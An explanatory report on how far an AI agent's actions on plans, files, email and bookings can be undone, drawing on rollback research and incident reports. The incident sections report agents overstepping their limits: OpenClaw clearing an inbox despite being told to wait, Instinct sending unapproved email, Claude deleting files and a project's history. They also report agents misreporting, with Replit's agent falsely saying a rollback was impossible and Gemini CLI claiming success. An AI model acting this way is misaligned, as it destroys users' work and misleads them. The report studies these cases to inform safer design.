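| Book a table, with free cancellation until Thursday noon | Booking reference and deadline | Cancel the booking | The restaurant's record |
| Email seven guests | Addresses and the text | Email them that the dinner is off | Seven people who know about the plan, and anything they did because of it |
| Pay a $160 deposit | Receipt and refund terms | Ask for a refund | A loss of $40, which the restaurant keeps |

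On Monday evening, the user calls the dinner off. The agent undoes its steps in reverse order, first asking for the refund, then writing to the guests, then cancelling the table. If the restaurant refunds deposits only while a booking exists, an agent that cancelled the table first would lose the whole $160 instead of $40.

However, the agent doesn't need to undo this dinner in strict reverse order. The refund has to come before the cancellation, but the emails don't depend on either. The agent should write to the guests immediately, since one of them may be about to turn down another invitation. An agent that stores the dependencies between steps, as in SagaLLM, can work out which steps have to wait for others.

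### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

More often, the user wants to change a plan rather than abandon it. Zhai and colleagues give a simple rule for deciding how much to undo. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it where it can, and makes a new plan. If the user moves the dinner to Saturday, the earliest conflict is the table booking, so the agent keeps its draft and undoes the three steps that followed the draft.

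The argument for the rule is short. Suppose the agent has taken *n* steps and the earliest conflict is step *b*. The agent must choose a number *k* of steps to keep, and *k* can be at most *b* − 1, because otherwise it would keep the conflicting step. The cost of keeping *k* steps is

cost(*k*) = compensation for steps *k* + 1 to *n* + work discarded in those steps

If neither part gets smaller as the agent rolls back further, the cheapest choice is the largest *k* allowed, which is *b* − 1. This needs three assumptions:

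- Only compensable and irreversible steps can make the part that the agent keeps unsuitable for the new request.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never discards less work.

The last assumption is true almost by definition. The assumption about compensation could fail if cancelling a flight and hotel together costs less than cancelling the hotel alone, though Zhai and colleagues saw no such discounts in their tests. The assumption about suitability is more doubtful. For example, searching for restaurants with free tables on Friday changes nothing that would need undoing, but the results are useless for Saturday.

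A bigger limitation is that the proof compares only different places to cut the sequence, and doesn't cover undoing some later steps while keeping others. Suppose the user remembers that the invitation should have asked guests not to bring presents. The earliest conflict is the invitation, so the rule also has the agent reverse the deposit, losing $40, and then pay it again. With selective undo, the agent would leave the deposit in place and just send seven short emails.

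Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of event planning, travel and publishing a report. Their main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each of seven methods. DeepSeek-V3 was the agent, and quality was scored from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Steps wasted per run | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
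| Continue with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rolling back gave about the same quality as restarting and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps, but it used about 17% more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

The design of the experiment also favoured the rule. The change always came immediately after the first hard-to-undo step and always contradicted it, so there was only one such step to compensate for, and no unaffected deposits came after it. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the language model, when changes came after all the hard-to-undo steps, the rule wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67. The rule still had a clear advantage, but the restart wasted less than four times as many steps.

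Rolling back and restarting may not produce results of similar quality with other models either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, restarting scored 2.48, and ignoring the user scored 2.08. An agent can use the rule to find where to resume, but it still has to make a good new plan.

### The agent's memory and the outside world

During a rollback, the agent also has to discard its old plan. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's own memory from the state of the world. The memory is mostly text that the model reads before choosing its next action, so software can always restore an earlier version by deleting whatever came after it. If the agent deletes everything after "draft the invitation", it no longer remembers the table, the emails or the deposit, but the restaurant still has the booking and seven guests still expect dinner on Friday.

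Restoring only the agent's memory can make matters worse, because an agent with no record of the booking can't cancel it and may well book a second table. The rollback method therefore gives the agent both its shortened memory and the state of the world after compensation.

A model can get past events wrong even when nothing has been rolled back. In one of Chang and Geng's puzzles, a driver reaches an airport at 12:40 to collect wedding guests, and a traffic alert arrives at 1:00. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, made a new plan in which the driver was still at the wedding venue at 1:00. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent this. A personal agent needs a similar log, stored where a rollback can't erase it.

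### Putting the irreversible steps last

Monday evening's cancellation would have done less harm if the agent had worked in a different order. It could have booked the table on Monday, because cancelling is free, but only drafted the invitations. It would then have sent them on Tuesday evening and paid the deposit on Thursday morning, shortly before the restaurant's deadline. When the user called the dinner off on Monday evening, the agent would only have had to cancel the booking, without sending apologies or losing the user $40.

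Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of reordering because no planning method can remove the extra work of compensating for a step the agent has already taken. Their other suggestion is to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel. In their timing test, a change that arrived before any hard-to-undo step wasted nothing, whether the agent rolled back or restarted.

Waiting also has a cost, so delay is worthwhile only when *qC* is greater than *D*, where *q* is the chance that the user changes the plan during the delay, *C* is the cost of undoing the step and *D* is the cost of waiting. With a one-in-ten chance of a change before Thursday, delaying the deposit saves $4 on average. That justifies the delay if the restaurant holds the table in the meantime, but not if it might give the table to someone else.

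It is harder to decide when to send the invitations, because a guest who hears on Tuesday may have made other plans on Monday. The agent also can't send them last, because it needs the replies to know whether to pay a deposit for eight. It can still show the user the guest list and the draft on Monday, so that the user can correct a wrong name or date before the invitations go out.

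## Files and documents

Changes to files are among the easier ones for an agent to undo. The user usually owns the files, no shop or restaurant has to agree to undo anything, and many storage services keep old versions. But how much can be recovered depends on what the agent did. Renaming a file doesn't change its contents, editing may leave an earlier version behind, and permanent deletion leaves nothing to recover unless somebody made a backup.

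### What each operation takes to undo

| Operation | Route back | Undo window | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | None needed | – | The agent may later repeat the contents to somebody else |
| Creating | Delete the new file | No limit | The user may not know the file is there |
| Editing | Restore an earlier version, or reverse only the agent's changes | As long as the service keeps the version | Restoring the whole file erases later edits |
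| Moving or renaming | Restore the old place or name | No limit | Nobody recorded the old place, or links to the file have broken |
| Overwriting | Restore an earlier version | As for editing | Without version history, there is nothing to restore |
| Deleting to a bin | Restore from the bin | Often 30 days | Somebody empties the bin first |
| Deleting permanently | Restore a backup | As long as the backup exists | Work done since the backup is lost |
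| Changing who can see a file | Withdraw access | Until somebody opens the file | A reader remembers the contents or has copied them |

Most of these recovery methods take a few minutes for a single file, and users can normally carry them out alone unless the file belongs to someone else. Microsoft's *Restore files deleted from your OneDrive* explains that users of the storage service can restore only files from their own OneDrive. If an agent deletes a colleague's spreadsheet from a shared folder, the colleague may have to restore it.

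A failed move can destroy files, even though a successful one preserves their contents. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a July 2025 case involving Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. A user asked it to rename a folder and move the files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked, moving each file to the missing folder's path. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before it. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and reported success. That folder would have been empty whether or not the files survived, so the agent needed to check the destination, ideally after moving the first file.

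Sharing a file doesn't change its contents, so a backup doesn't help once somebody has read it. According to Google, other people can still open a shared Drive file after its owner moves it to the bin, until the service permanently deletes it. An agent that shares the wrong document therefore can't immediately cut off access by binning it.

Drive's activity log can help a user find out what an agent did. Google's *Check activity & file versions* lists edits, comments, renames, moves, uploads and sharing among the changes the log may show. It doesn't list opening a file, so the user may learn that the agent shared a document but not whether anyone read it.

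### How long bins and old versions last

Google keeps files in the Drive bin for 30 days and then deletes them permanently. Microsoft keeps deleted OneDrive files for 30 days on personal accounts, and for 93 days on work or school accounts unless an administrator has changed the setting. iCloud and Dropbox also keep deleted files for a limited time, which on Dropbox depends on the user's plan.

These periods are long enough for a file in daily use but short for one that the user rarely needs. If somebody opens a file once a year, at no particular time, the chance of noticing that it is gone is about 8% within 30 days and about 25% within 93 days. If an agent deletes last year's tax records in May, they may well be unrecoverable by the time the user wants them.

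When a OneDrive recycle bin is full, Microsoft deletes the oldest items after three days. An agent could fill the bin by mistakenly deleting one large folder, which would leave the user much less time to recover anything.

Google Drive may delete old versions of PDFs, images and other files not created in Google's own editors after 30 days or once there are 100 newer versions. An agent that saves after every small change could produce 100 versions in an afternoon, which could lead Google to delete the user's last good copy. The user can prevent this by marking that copy "Keep forever" before the agent starts. Version histories in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides follow different rules.

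Microsoft 365 subscribers can restore their whole OneDrive to any point in the last 30 days. This would help someone whose agent had scrambled six hundred files, but it would also undo all their own changes since that point.

### Commands and synchronisation

On a Mac or Linux computer, a typed command such as *rm* deletes a file without moving it to the bin, which belongs to the desktop program people use to manage their files. The command removes the file's entry from its folder and marks the space as free. Recovery software can sometimes find the contents before something else overwrites them, but this isn't reliable.

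Many agents that work on a user's own computer do so through commands, and one command can affect an enormous number of files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds all of a person's files, for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an agent deleted another home directory while the developer was testing protections against such deletions.

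A program that keeps a folder identical on a laptop, a phone and a cloud server has to copy deletions as well as edits, or deleted files would keep coming back. A second synchronised device is therefore a poor backup. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* explains that with Google's desktop program, moving a file to the computer's bin also moves it to the bin on the web.

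Deleting a file in the cloud also deletes the copy on the computer, and the user may then look for it in the wrong bin. Before May 2026, a OneDrive file deleted online could still turn up in the bin of a computer that held a copy. Microsoft's *OneDrive files deleted from cloud will no longer appear* announced that from that month the program would remove such files directly from the disk. Users can't opt out, and have to recover the file from the bin on the OneDrive website. If an agent works through a connection to the cloud account, the files it deletes will probably be in that online bin.

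A file deleted by a careless command may still be recoverable if it was in a synchronised folder, even when the computer's own bin is empty. The synchronising program usually passes the deletion on to the cloud service, which puts its own copy of the file in the online bin.

### The law professor's lecture notes

William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, nearly lost an old set of lecture notes after he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update their page numbers and went to lunch. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the incident to November 4, 2026.

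Baude returned to a message in which Claude admitted deleting two sets of material. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) identifies them as the final syllabus for the autumn 2026 course he was then teaching and a year of lecture notes, made up of every top-level file in the folder called "Class N 2023". Claude hadn't finished the original task either. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that it had found one wrong reference, involving pages 484 and 485, but hadn't corrected it.

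Baude recovered all the files through Dropbox. In the Polish translation of Claude's message in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Claude says the files cannot be recovered. In Sina's Chinese version, Claude says only that they have not been restored yet, which fits better with its suggestion to try Dropbox.

Nobody has published an account of how the deletion happened. Cross notes that neither the model nor the program connecting it to Baude's files is public, so it is unclear whether Claude ran a deletion command, misused a file tool or did something else.

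The outcome was good partly because Claude reported the mistake before Baude noticed it. Without that message, he would probably have noticed within days that the syllabus was gone, but he might not have opened the 2023 notes until he next taught from them. By then the old copies might have expired.

Cross concludes that the safety copy has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. That is good advice, but Baude's copy may not have met this standard, since Sina reports that Claude also raised the possibility of attempting the recovery itself. An agent with full access to a Dropbox account might also be able to delete files from the account's history.

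An agent can delete a project's version history along with its files, as in a developer's account from September that Cross also relays. The developer told a Claude agent to modify only a test copy of a project. The copy contained a junction, a Windows shortcut that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent followed it and deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds. It also deleted the project's local Git history. Git keeps past versions in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the whole project deletes them too.

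An agent's claim about whether recovery is possible also needs checking. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's database and then told him that he couldn't roll it back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

### Restoring a file that has changed since

Baude could restore his files without losing anything because they had simply disappeared. But restoring a file after a bad edit may erase useful work that somebody added before anyone noticed the problem.

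Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file from a copy saved before the edit. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the agent's version with both the saved copy and the current file to tell the agent's changes from later ones. It then removed the agent's changes and kept the later ones, unless the two overlapped.

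| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | No restoration, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Somebody edits the same line | Later edit lost | No restoration, later edit kept | No restoration, later edit kept |

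Each cell describes four tests, all with the same result. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all eight tests where there was any. In another 12 tests, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, and it withheld the agent's edit.

The four tests differed only in how the text was encoded, with plain or accented characters and two styles of line ending, so they are closer to one test than to four. The later edit always came after the agent's edit was finished, and never during the restoration. The experiment also didn't cover photographs or spreadsheets, which are much harder to merge than paragraphs. But the saved copy failed because of how that method works, so the failure doesn't depend on the sample.

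Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem when they tried six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program found in many apps. They ran 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, and got identical results when they repeated them all.

In Git, an agent saves a set of changes as a commit, and a standard command can undo the latest one. This worked for an ordinary commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command undid the colleague's commit instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. When the agent had committed while merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. The registry lists this tool as restorable, so that label needs a condition.

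In a more worrying case from the database tests, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi found a better method for reversing changes to existing rows. The database's own rollback command did nothing because the database had already made the agent's change permanent. Before the change, they saved the old value, and they restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This preserved any later edits to that row or to others. An agent that updates a household budget or a contact list could use the same rule for each entry.

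### Text that nobody saved

Version history covers only saved work, so an agent that closes the wrong browser tab can destroy a half-written message that no service has stored. Waghmare and Sufi put two made-up drafts into local test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. They either opened the page's address again or used the browser's "reopen closed tab" command.

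Neither reopening the tab nor opening the address again recovered unsaved text from a rich editor (a text box that allows bold type and bullet points) in any of the three browsers. In a plain text box, two of the browsers could recover unsaved text when the tab was reopened, but none could when the address was opened again. When a page stored the draft in the browser after every change, both methods restored it exactly in all three browsers. Another page stored only the first edit, and often only that edit came back.

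In Chromium and Firefox, a browser with a separate profile (its own set of stored data) recovered nothing, even from the page that saved after every change. The same may happen when an agent works in its own cloud browser, because a draft stored there wouldn't be in the user's browser.

The tests covered 46 cases each for Chromium and Firefox and 20 for Safari, all run twice with the same two drafts. The results show that an agent shouldn't assume a closed tab can be reopened with its contents. The tests can't be used to estimate how often an agent would lose somebody's text, because they didn't include real websites, many of which save drafts on their own servers.

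### Making file work restorable

The most useful safeguard is a copy made before the change, provided the agent confirms that the copy exists and has no way to alter it afterwards. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups and stored versions that can't be overwritten. Copies of documents take little storage. Six hundred files of 200 kilobytes each take up 120 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. The system should also keep the version the agent produced, or at least a fingerprint of it, because nobody can tell which changes the agent made from the original and the current file alone.

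Keeping a copy of a file does not guarantee that an edit can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi examined 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, and only 15 met their conditions for recovery from a private copy. All 15 were restored exactly in a simulated store.

Deleted files should go to a bin that the agent can't empty. This uses storage space, since Google counts binned files towards the user's limit until it deletes them. Many tasks don't require deletion. Baude's agent was updating page numbers, which it could have done with a tool that only edited the notes it was working on.

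Limits on batch size give the user a chance to stop a mistake before it affects more files. Microsoft says the OneDrive mobile app deletes at most 200 files at a time. The developer who lost 48,000 files in 103 seconds was losing them too fast for anyone to intervene.

A small first batch is particularly useful for finding misunderstandings. If an agent gets a fraction *p* of files wrong, and the user checks the first *b* carefully, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is

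1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*

If the user checks the first 20 of 600 files, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 88% if the agent gets one file in ten wrong, but only 18% if it gets one in a hundred wrong. The user will probably catch a misunderstood filing rule before the agent reaches the other 580 files, but still needs the saved copies to undo occasional mistakes.

Before restoring an earlier version of a file, the agent should check whether the file has changed since its own edit. If later changes don't overlap with that edit, a merge can remove the edit and keep the rest. If they do overlap, or the file isn't text, the agent can save the old version under a new name alongside the current one and let the user choose. This creates an extra file and takes a few minutes of comparison, but it preserves everyone's work.

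## Email and messages

An agent that sorts a mailbox works on things the user owns, much as it does with files, so the user can usually put everything back. Sending a message puts a copy in someone else's account, and how much the user can repair then depends on what the recipient has read, remembered or done.

### Ten things an agent does with mail

| Operation | Route back | Undo window | What can remain |
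|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Mark the message as unread | No limit | Copies that the agent's company keeps |
| Labelling | Remove the label | No limit | Nothing |
| Archiving | Move the message back to the inbox | No limit | A deadline the user missed in the meantime |
| Drafting | Delete the draft | Until somebody sends it | Nothing |
| Deleting | Restore from the bin | 30 days in Gmail | Nothing, if the user notices in time |
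| Unsubscribing | Subscribe again | Usually no limit | Missed issues |
| Creating a filter or forwarding rule | Delete the rule, then find the mail it affected | No limit for the rule itself | Forwarded copies in somebody else's account |
| Replying | Cancel during a hold; afterwards, send a correction | Seconds | Whatever the recipient has read |
| Sending to a new recipient | As for replying | Seconds | The same, and a stranger has the user's address |
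| Posting to a group | Delete the post, then write to those who saw it | Depends on the app | Whatever each member has read or copied |

Reading email changes almost nothing in the mailbox, but the agent's company may keep what the agent has read. Claire Vo, who tested Instinct, received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting it. According to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), the assistant told her it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The assistant may have been wrong about how its company stores data, but stored copies would explain the summary. Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until its developers added a deletion tool after public complaints. The same article calls reading recoverable, unlike sending. That is true of the mailbox, but disconnecting an agent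 doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere.

Drafting and sending an email are at opposite ends of the reversibility scale, although only one click separates them. A draft sits in the user's own mailbox, where the user can change or delete it, and normally nobody else has seen it. Once the recipient has read the email, nobody can take it back, though classification schemes disagree about whether a good correction makes up for a mistake. In Google's system for connecting other programs to Gmail, permission to manage drafts has long included permission to send them, so a user who wants an agent that only drafts has to rely on the agent's own settings.

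In August, Instinct sent an email for Katie Jacobs Stanton without asking her, instead of stopping at a draft. She then disconnected her email account. The harm seems to have been small. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard because nobody had documented any harm. The entry mentions unauthorised "emails", though Stanton described only one. She did lose confidence in the product, and wrote that each successful action builds a little trust but a single unauthorised one can erase it.

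### The Meta researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it started clearing the inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

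Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit on text. The summary left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

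Accounts differ on how much mail the agent removed. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's admission that it had binned and archived hundreds of emails. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

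The agent's commands are better evidence than any of these descriptions. In the screenshot that Willison (2026) posted with a transcript, the agent searches a Gmail inbox and announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that isn't on its keep list. The mail therefore probably went to the trash, where Gmail would have kept it for 30 days, so the deletion looks reversible. None of these accounts mentions whether Yue restored the mail.

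The archived messages may have been harder to put back than the deleted ones. The bin contains only messages deleted in the last month, but archived messages are mixed in with years of other archived mail, and Gmail doesn't show when each one left the inbox. OpenClaw apologised and saved a rule to get approval in future, but a list of the messages it had moved would have been more useful.

### Stopping a message after pressing send

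Gmail's Undo Send feature delays delivery of a message by 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the sender's settings. If the sender clicks "Undo" in that time, the message becomes a draft again.

When an agent sends an email, the "Undo" button may appear in a cloud browser that nobody is watching. If the agent uses Gmail's API, Gmail probably sends the email without a delay for cancelling it, because "Undo" is a feature of Gmail's website and apps.

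A longer hold would help more. An agent working through the Gmail website can hold a message for an hour by scheduling it instead of sending it immediately, and the user can cancel it until it goes out. If the agent also notifies the user, the user is much more likely to catch a mistake. An hour's delay would be a nuisance when arranging tonight's dinner, but most emails to an insurance company can wait that long.

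Outlook's recall feature removes a delivered message from the recipient's mailbox. It works only if both people have work or school accounts in the same organisation, so it can't recall a message sent to a Gmail address or another company. The older version failed if the recipient had already opened the message. The newer one can remove opened messages too, unless an administrator has turned this off, but by then the recipient may have read or copied the contents. Personal Outlook.com accounts can instead hold a message for up to 10 seconds before sending it.

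Messaging apps usually deliver immediately and let the sender delete or edit the message afterwards. These are the limits that some of the main services have used in recent years:

| Service | Delete for everyone | Edit | What the recipient may have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | About two days | 15 minutes | The original, then a notice that the sender deleted it |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | The original, a notice that the sender withdrew it, and earlier versions of an edited message |
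| Telegram, private chats | No limit | 48 hours | The original; deletion leaves no notice |
| Slack | Set by the workspace | Set by the workspace | The original, perhaps also in a notification |
| Ordinary text message | Not possible | Not possible | The original |

Companies change these limits, so an agent should look up the current one before relying on it. WhatsApp, for example, allowed only seven minutes for deletion when it introduced the feature in 2017. Deleting a message can also draw attention to it, because a recipient who sees a deletion notice may well ask what the message said.

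A time limit for withdrawing messages that is long enough for one may be far too short for hundreds. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and it began sending more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts. If 500 messages went out at once, a person who took five seconds to withdraw each one could withdraw only 24 within the two-minute limit.

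### Why disclosure can't be undone

Deleting a message doesn't remove what the reader has learned. The sender also can't check whether the reader took a screenshot or forwarded the message. Even if the app marks a message as unread, the recipient may have seen the first lines in a lock-screen notification.

Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) reported in October that an agent called Grok Bot had exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending to people at work. Ancell attributes the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) attributes it to confusion between chat names, which led the agent to post a bank statement in a general company channel. Both explanations could be true. Sharing a computer could have given an agent access to the statement, and the agent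 could then have misread a chat name and posted it in the wrong channel.

InternetUA's brief report doesn't mention whether Mac deleted the post. Deleting it quickly would have stopped more colleagues from finding it in the channel, but those who had already opened the statement would still know how he spends his money. Some companies also set Slack to keep deleted messages, which administrators can retrieve.

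A user can sometimes limit the harm from a disclosure by changing the information that got out. Changing an exposed password takes a minute or two, and a bank can replace a card within days, though a thief may use either first. A bank balance goes out of date on its own. A home address is much harder to change. The user whose address Muse gave out could ask the recipient to forget it, but the only sure remedy would be to move house. A medical diagnosis can't be changed at all. All these disclosures are irreversible, but some leave the user at risk for a day and others for years.

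Official recipients may have to keep what they receive. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's apparently unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. If this happened, the user could send an explanation but could hardly expect the bureau to delete the first email.

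### What a correction can repair

If a landlord writes to propose raising the rent by $150 a month and the user's agent replies, the agent could make four quite different mistakes.

A factual error by the agent, such as telling the landlord that the lease ends in May instead of June, is the easiest mistake to repair. A second email with the right month in its first line fixes it completely if it arrives before the landlord advertises the flat.

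If an agent sends a rude reply to the user's landlord, the user can apologise, but the landlord has still read it and may think less of the user. Experts in workshops held by Zhang and colleagues noted that an inappropriate message can change how others see its sender. Explaining that an agent wrote the email might help, but it might also annoy a landlord who thought the matter deserved the user's own attention.

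If an agent sends a reply meant for the user's landlord to a neighbour with the same first name, the user can send it again to the right address. The neighbour has also learned what the user pays in rent. The user can ask the neighbour to delete the email, but the neighbour will still know the figure.

The agent might also accept the rent increase, which would cost the user $1,800 a year. A correction alone can't settle this, because the landlord may insist on the agreement. An email can form a contract in many places, and whether the user could get out of this one would depend on local law and the email's wording. The user should write immediately, before the landlord relies on the acceptance by turning down another tenant. The landlord may agree to ignore it as a favour, but the mistake is hard to recover from, even though it revealed nothing secret.

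Corrections are less reliable with groups. Suppose each recipient acts on an email at a random time, after *m* hours on average and independently of the others. The chance that a correction sent *t* hours later reaches all *k* recipients before they act is

e^(−*kt*/*m*)

If people take two days on average to act on an email, a correction sent two hours after it has a 96% chance of reaching a single recipient before they act. For a group of 20, the chance of reaching everyone in time is 43%. The real figure could be higher, because somebody in the group may spot the mistake and tell the others, or lower, because some people will read the first email and miss the second.

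### Filters that hide mail for months

People often discover that an email was wrong when somebody replies to it. Nothing similar alerts the user to a bad filter, because an inbox looks much the same whether a filter moved a message or nobody sent one. A workshop participant told Zhang and colleagues about a similar mistake. She had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice immediately, and the small change had a lasting effect on her learning.

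Suppose a user asks an agent to get rid of a furniture shop's advertisements, and the agent creates a filter that bins everything from the shop's address, including delivery notices and a product recall. If the filter bins three messages a week and the user discovers it after six months, it will have binned 78. Gmail deletes binned mail after 30 days, so the user could recover only about 13. If the filter had archived the messages instead, the user could recover all 78, but might not see the recall notice until five months after it arrived.

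An unwanted forwarding rule discloses more mail every day until somebody removes it. Gmail asks the owner of the receiving address to confirm before forwarding starts, which catches some typing errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can simply confirm. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports testers' worries that the assistant was easy to phish, meaning that an outsider could trick it with a deceptive message. If such a message led an agent to create a forwarding rule, deleting the rule later would protect only future mail.

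Unsubscribing can also go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent removes a user from a school's mailing list by mistake, the user can probably rejoin in a minute, but may not think to until after missing a parents' evening. The agent should keep a list of what it has unsubscribed from, because nothing in the inbox will remind the user.

Before creating a filter, an agent can find many of its mistakes by running it as a search over the last six months of mail. In the furniture shop example, the search would have turned up the old delivery notices alongside the advertisements. For the first month, the filter can label messages but leave them in the inbox, so that the user sees what it would have hidden. After that, the agent can send a monthly list of active filters with the number of messages each has caught, preferably with a few subject lines so that the user could notice something important,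 such as a product recall.

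## Calendars, reservations and travel

A private calendar entry is much like a file, because the user or the agent can change it back without anyone else knowing. Adding guests makes it more like correspondence, because other people can see the invitation. Bookings with a restaurant, hotel or airline are subject to its deadlines and fees, and a cancelled table, room or seat may no longer be available if the user wants it back.

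### What each operation takes to undo

| Operation | Route back | Undo window | Who must cooperate | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or editing a private entry | Delete it or change it back | Until the event | Nobody | Nothing |
| Inviting others | Cancel the event | Until a guest makes plans | The guests | Two notices each, and any plans they made |
| Moving a meeting | Move it back | Until somebody fills the old time | Every guest | A guest who can no longer come |
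| Declining a meeting | Accept it after all | Until the organiser replans | The organiser | A puzzled organiser |
| Booking a table or appointment | Cancel | Often until a day or two before | Usually only a booking system | A fee after the deadline |
| Booking a hotel | Cancel, if the rate allows it | From nothing to the day before arrival | A booking system; later, a manager with discretion | Up to the full price |
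| Booking a flight | Cancel | 24 hours for many US bookings | The airline's booking system | Money tied up for days |
| Cancelling any of these bookings | Book again | Until somebody else takes the place | Whoever has taken it | A higher price, or no place at all |

Deleting a private calendar entry is rarely serious. Google Calendar, for example, keeps deleted events in a bin for about 30 days. An edit can be harder to reverse because calendars seldom show what an entry used to contain. The agent should therefore note the old time before changing it.

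### Invitations

Saving an event with guests puts it in their calendars and usually emails them. An agent can instead create the event without guests, let the user check it, and then add the guests. Until the guests are added, the agent or user can change or delete the event without notifying them.

A program that edits a Google Calendar event can choose whether to email the guests. Skipping the email is sensible when the agent has only fixed a typo. But if the agent moves a meeting from two o'clock to four without emailing anyone, a guest who wrote down the old time may turn up at two.

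When a user restores an iCloud calendar from an archive, Apple's system cancels the scheduled events and creates them again, so guests may receive a batch of cancellations and new invitations. If only one entry is lost, retyping it disturbs guests less.

A user can reverse a mistakenly declined meeting with a click, but may not find out about the mistake in time. Some calendar programs remove declined meetings from view, so nothing reminds the user that the meeting is still happening. Before the user notices, the organiser may have given their place to somebody else or moved the meeting to a time when the user is busy.

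### A released slot may be gone

Cancelling reverses a booking, at worst for a fee, but rebooking reverses a cancellation only if nobody has taken the slot. A table of reversing calls, like the one in GoEX, could list each action as the reverse of the other, even though rebooking can fail.

The formula for a correction reaching one recipient in time works here too. If a released slot stays free for *m* hours on average, the chance that it is still free after *t* hours is

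e^(−*t*/*m*)

A user who notices a mistaken cancellation after two hours has about a 2% chance of getting the table back at a popular restaurant where free tables stay open for half an hour on average. The chance is 97% at a dentist's office where free appointments stay open for three days on average. If the business keeps a waiting list, the slot may be filled within seconds.

The agent should therefore treat cancellation as the risky step in any change. To move a dinner from Friday to Saturday, it should book Saturday first and cancel Friday once the restaurant has confirmed the new booking. The user briefly has two reservations, which does no harm if both can be cancelled for free. If the restaurant refuses a second booking under the same name, its "change booking" function may move the reservation in one step.

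This is also a reason to be wary of undoing a whole plan and starting again. Zhai and colleagues counted the steps that a restart wasted in their simulations. With real bookings, a restart could also give up the last hotel room in town during a conference, and the new plan might need that room.

### Mistakes that surface on the day

A user in New York asks an agent to add a 7 pm dinner in Paris to their calendar. The agent enters it as 7 pm New York time, and the entry looks right at home. When the user lands in Paris, the phone switches to local time and shows the dinner at 1 am, with a reminder at midnight. By then the restaurant has given the table away and may have charged the user for the missed reservation.

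Wrong dates can stay hidden just as long, because most people don't reread a booking until they are about to use it. Even users who look at their calendar every morning may not notice the mistake until just before the event, and the deadline for undoing the booking is usually at least a day earlier.

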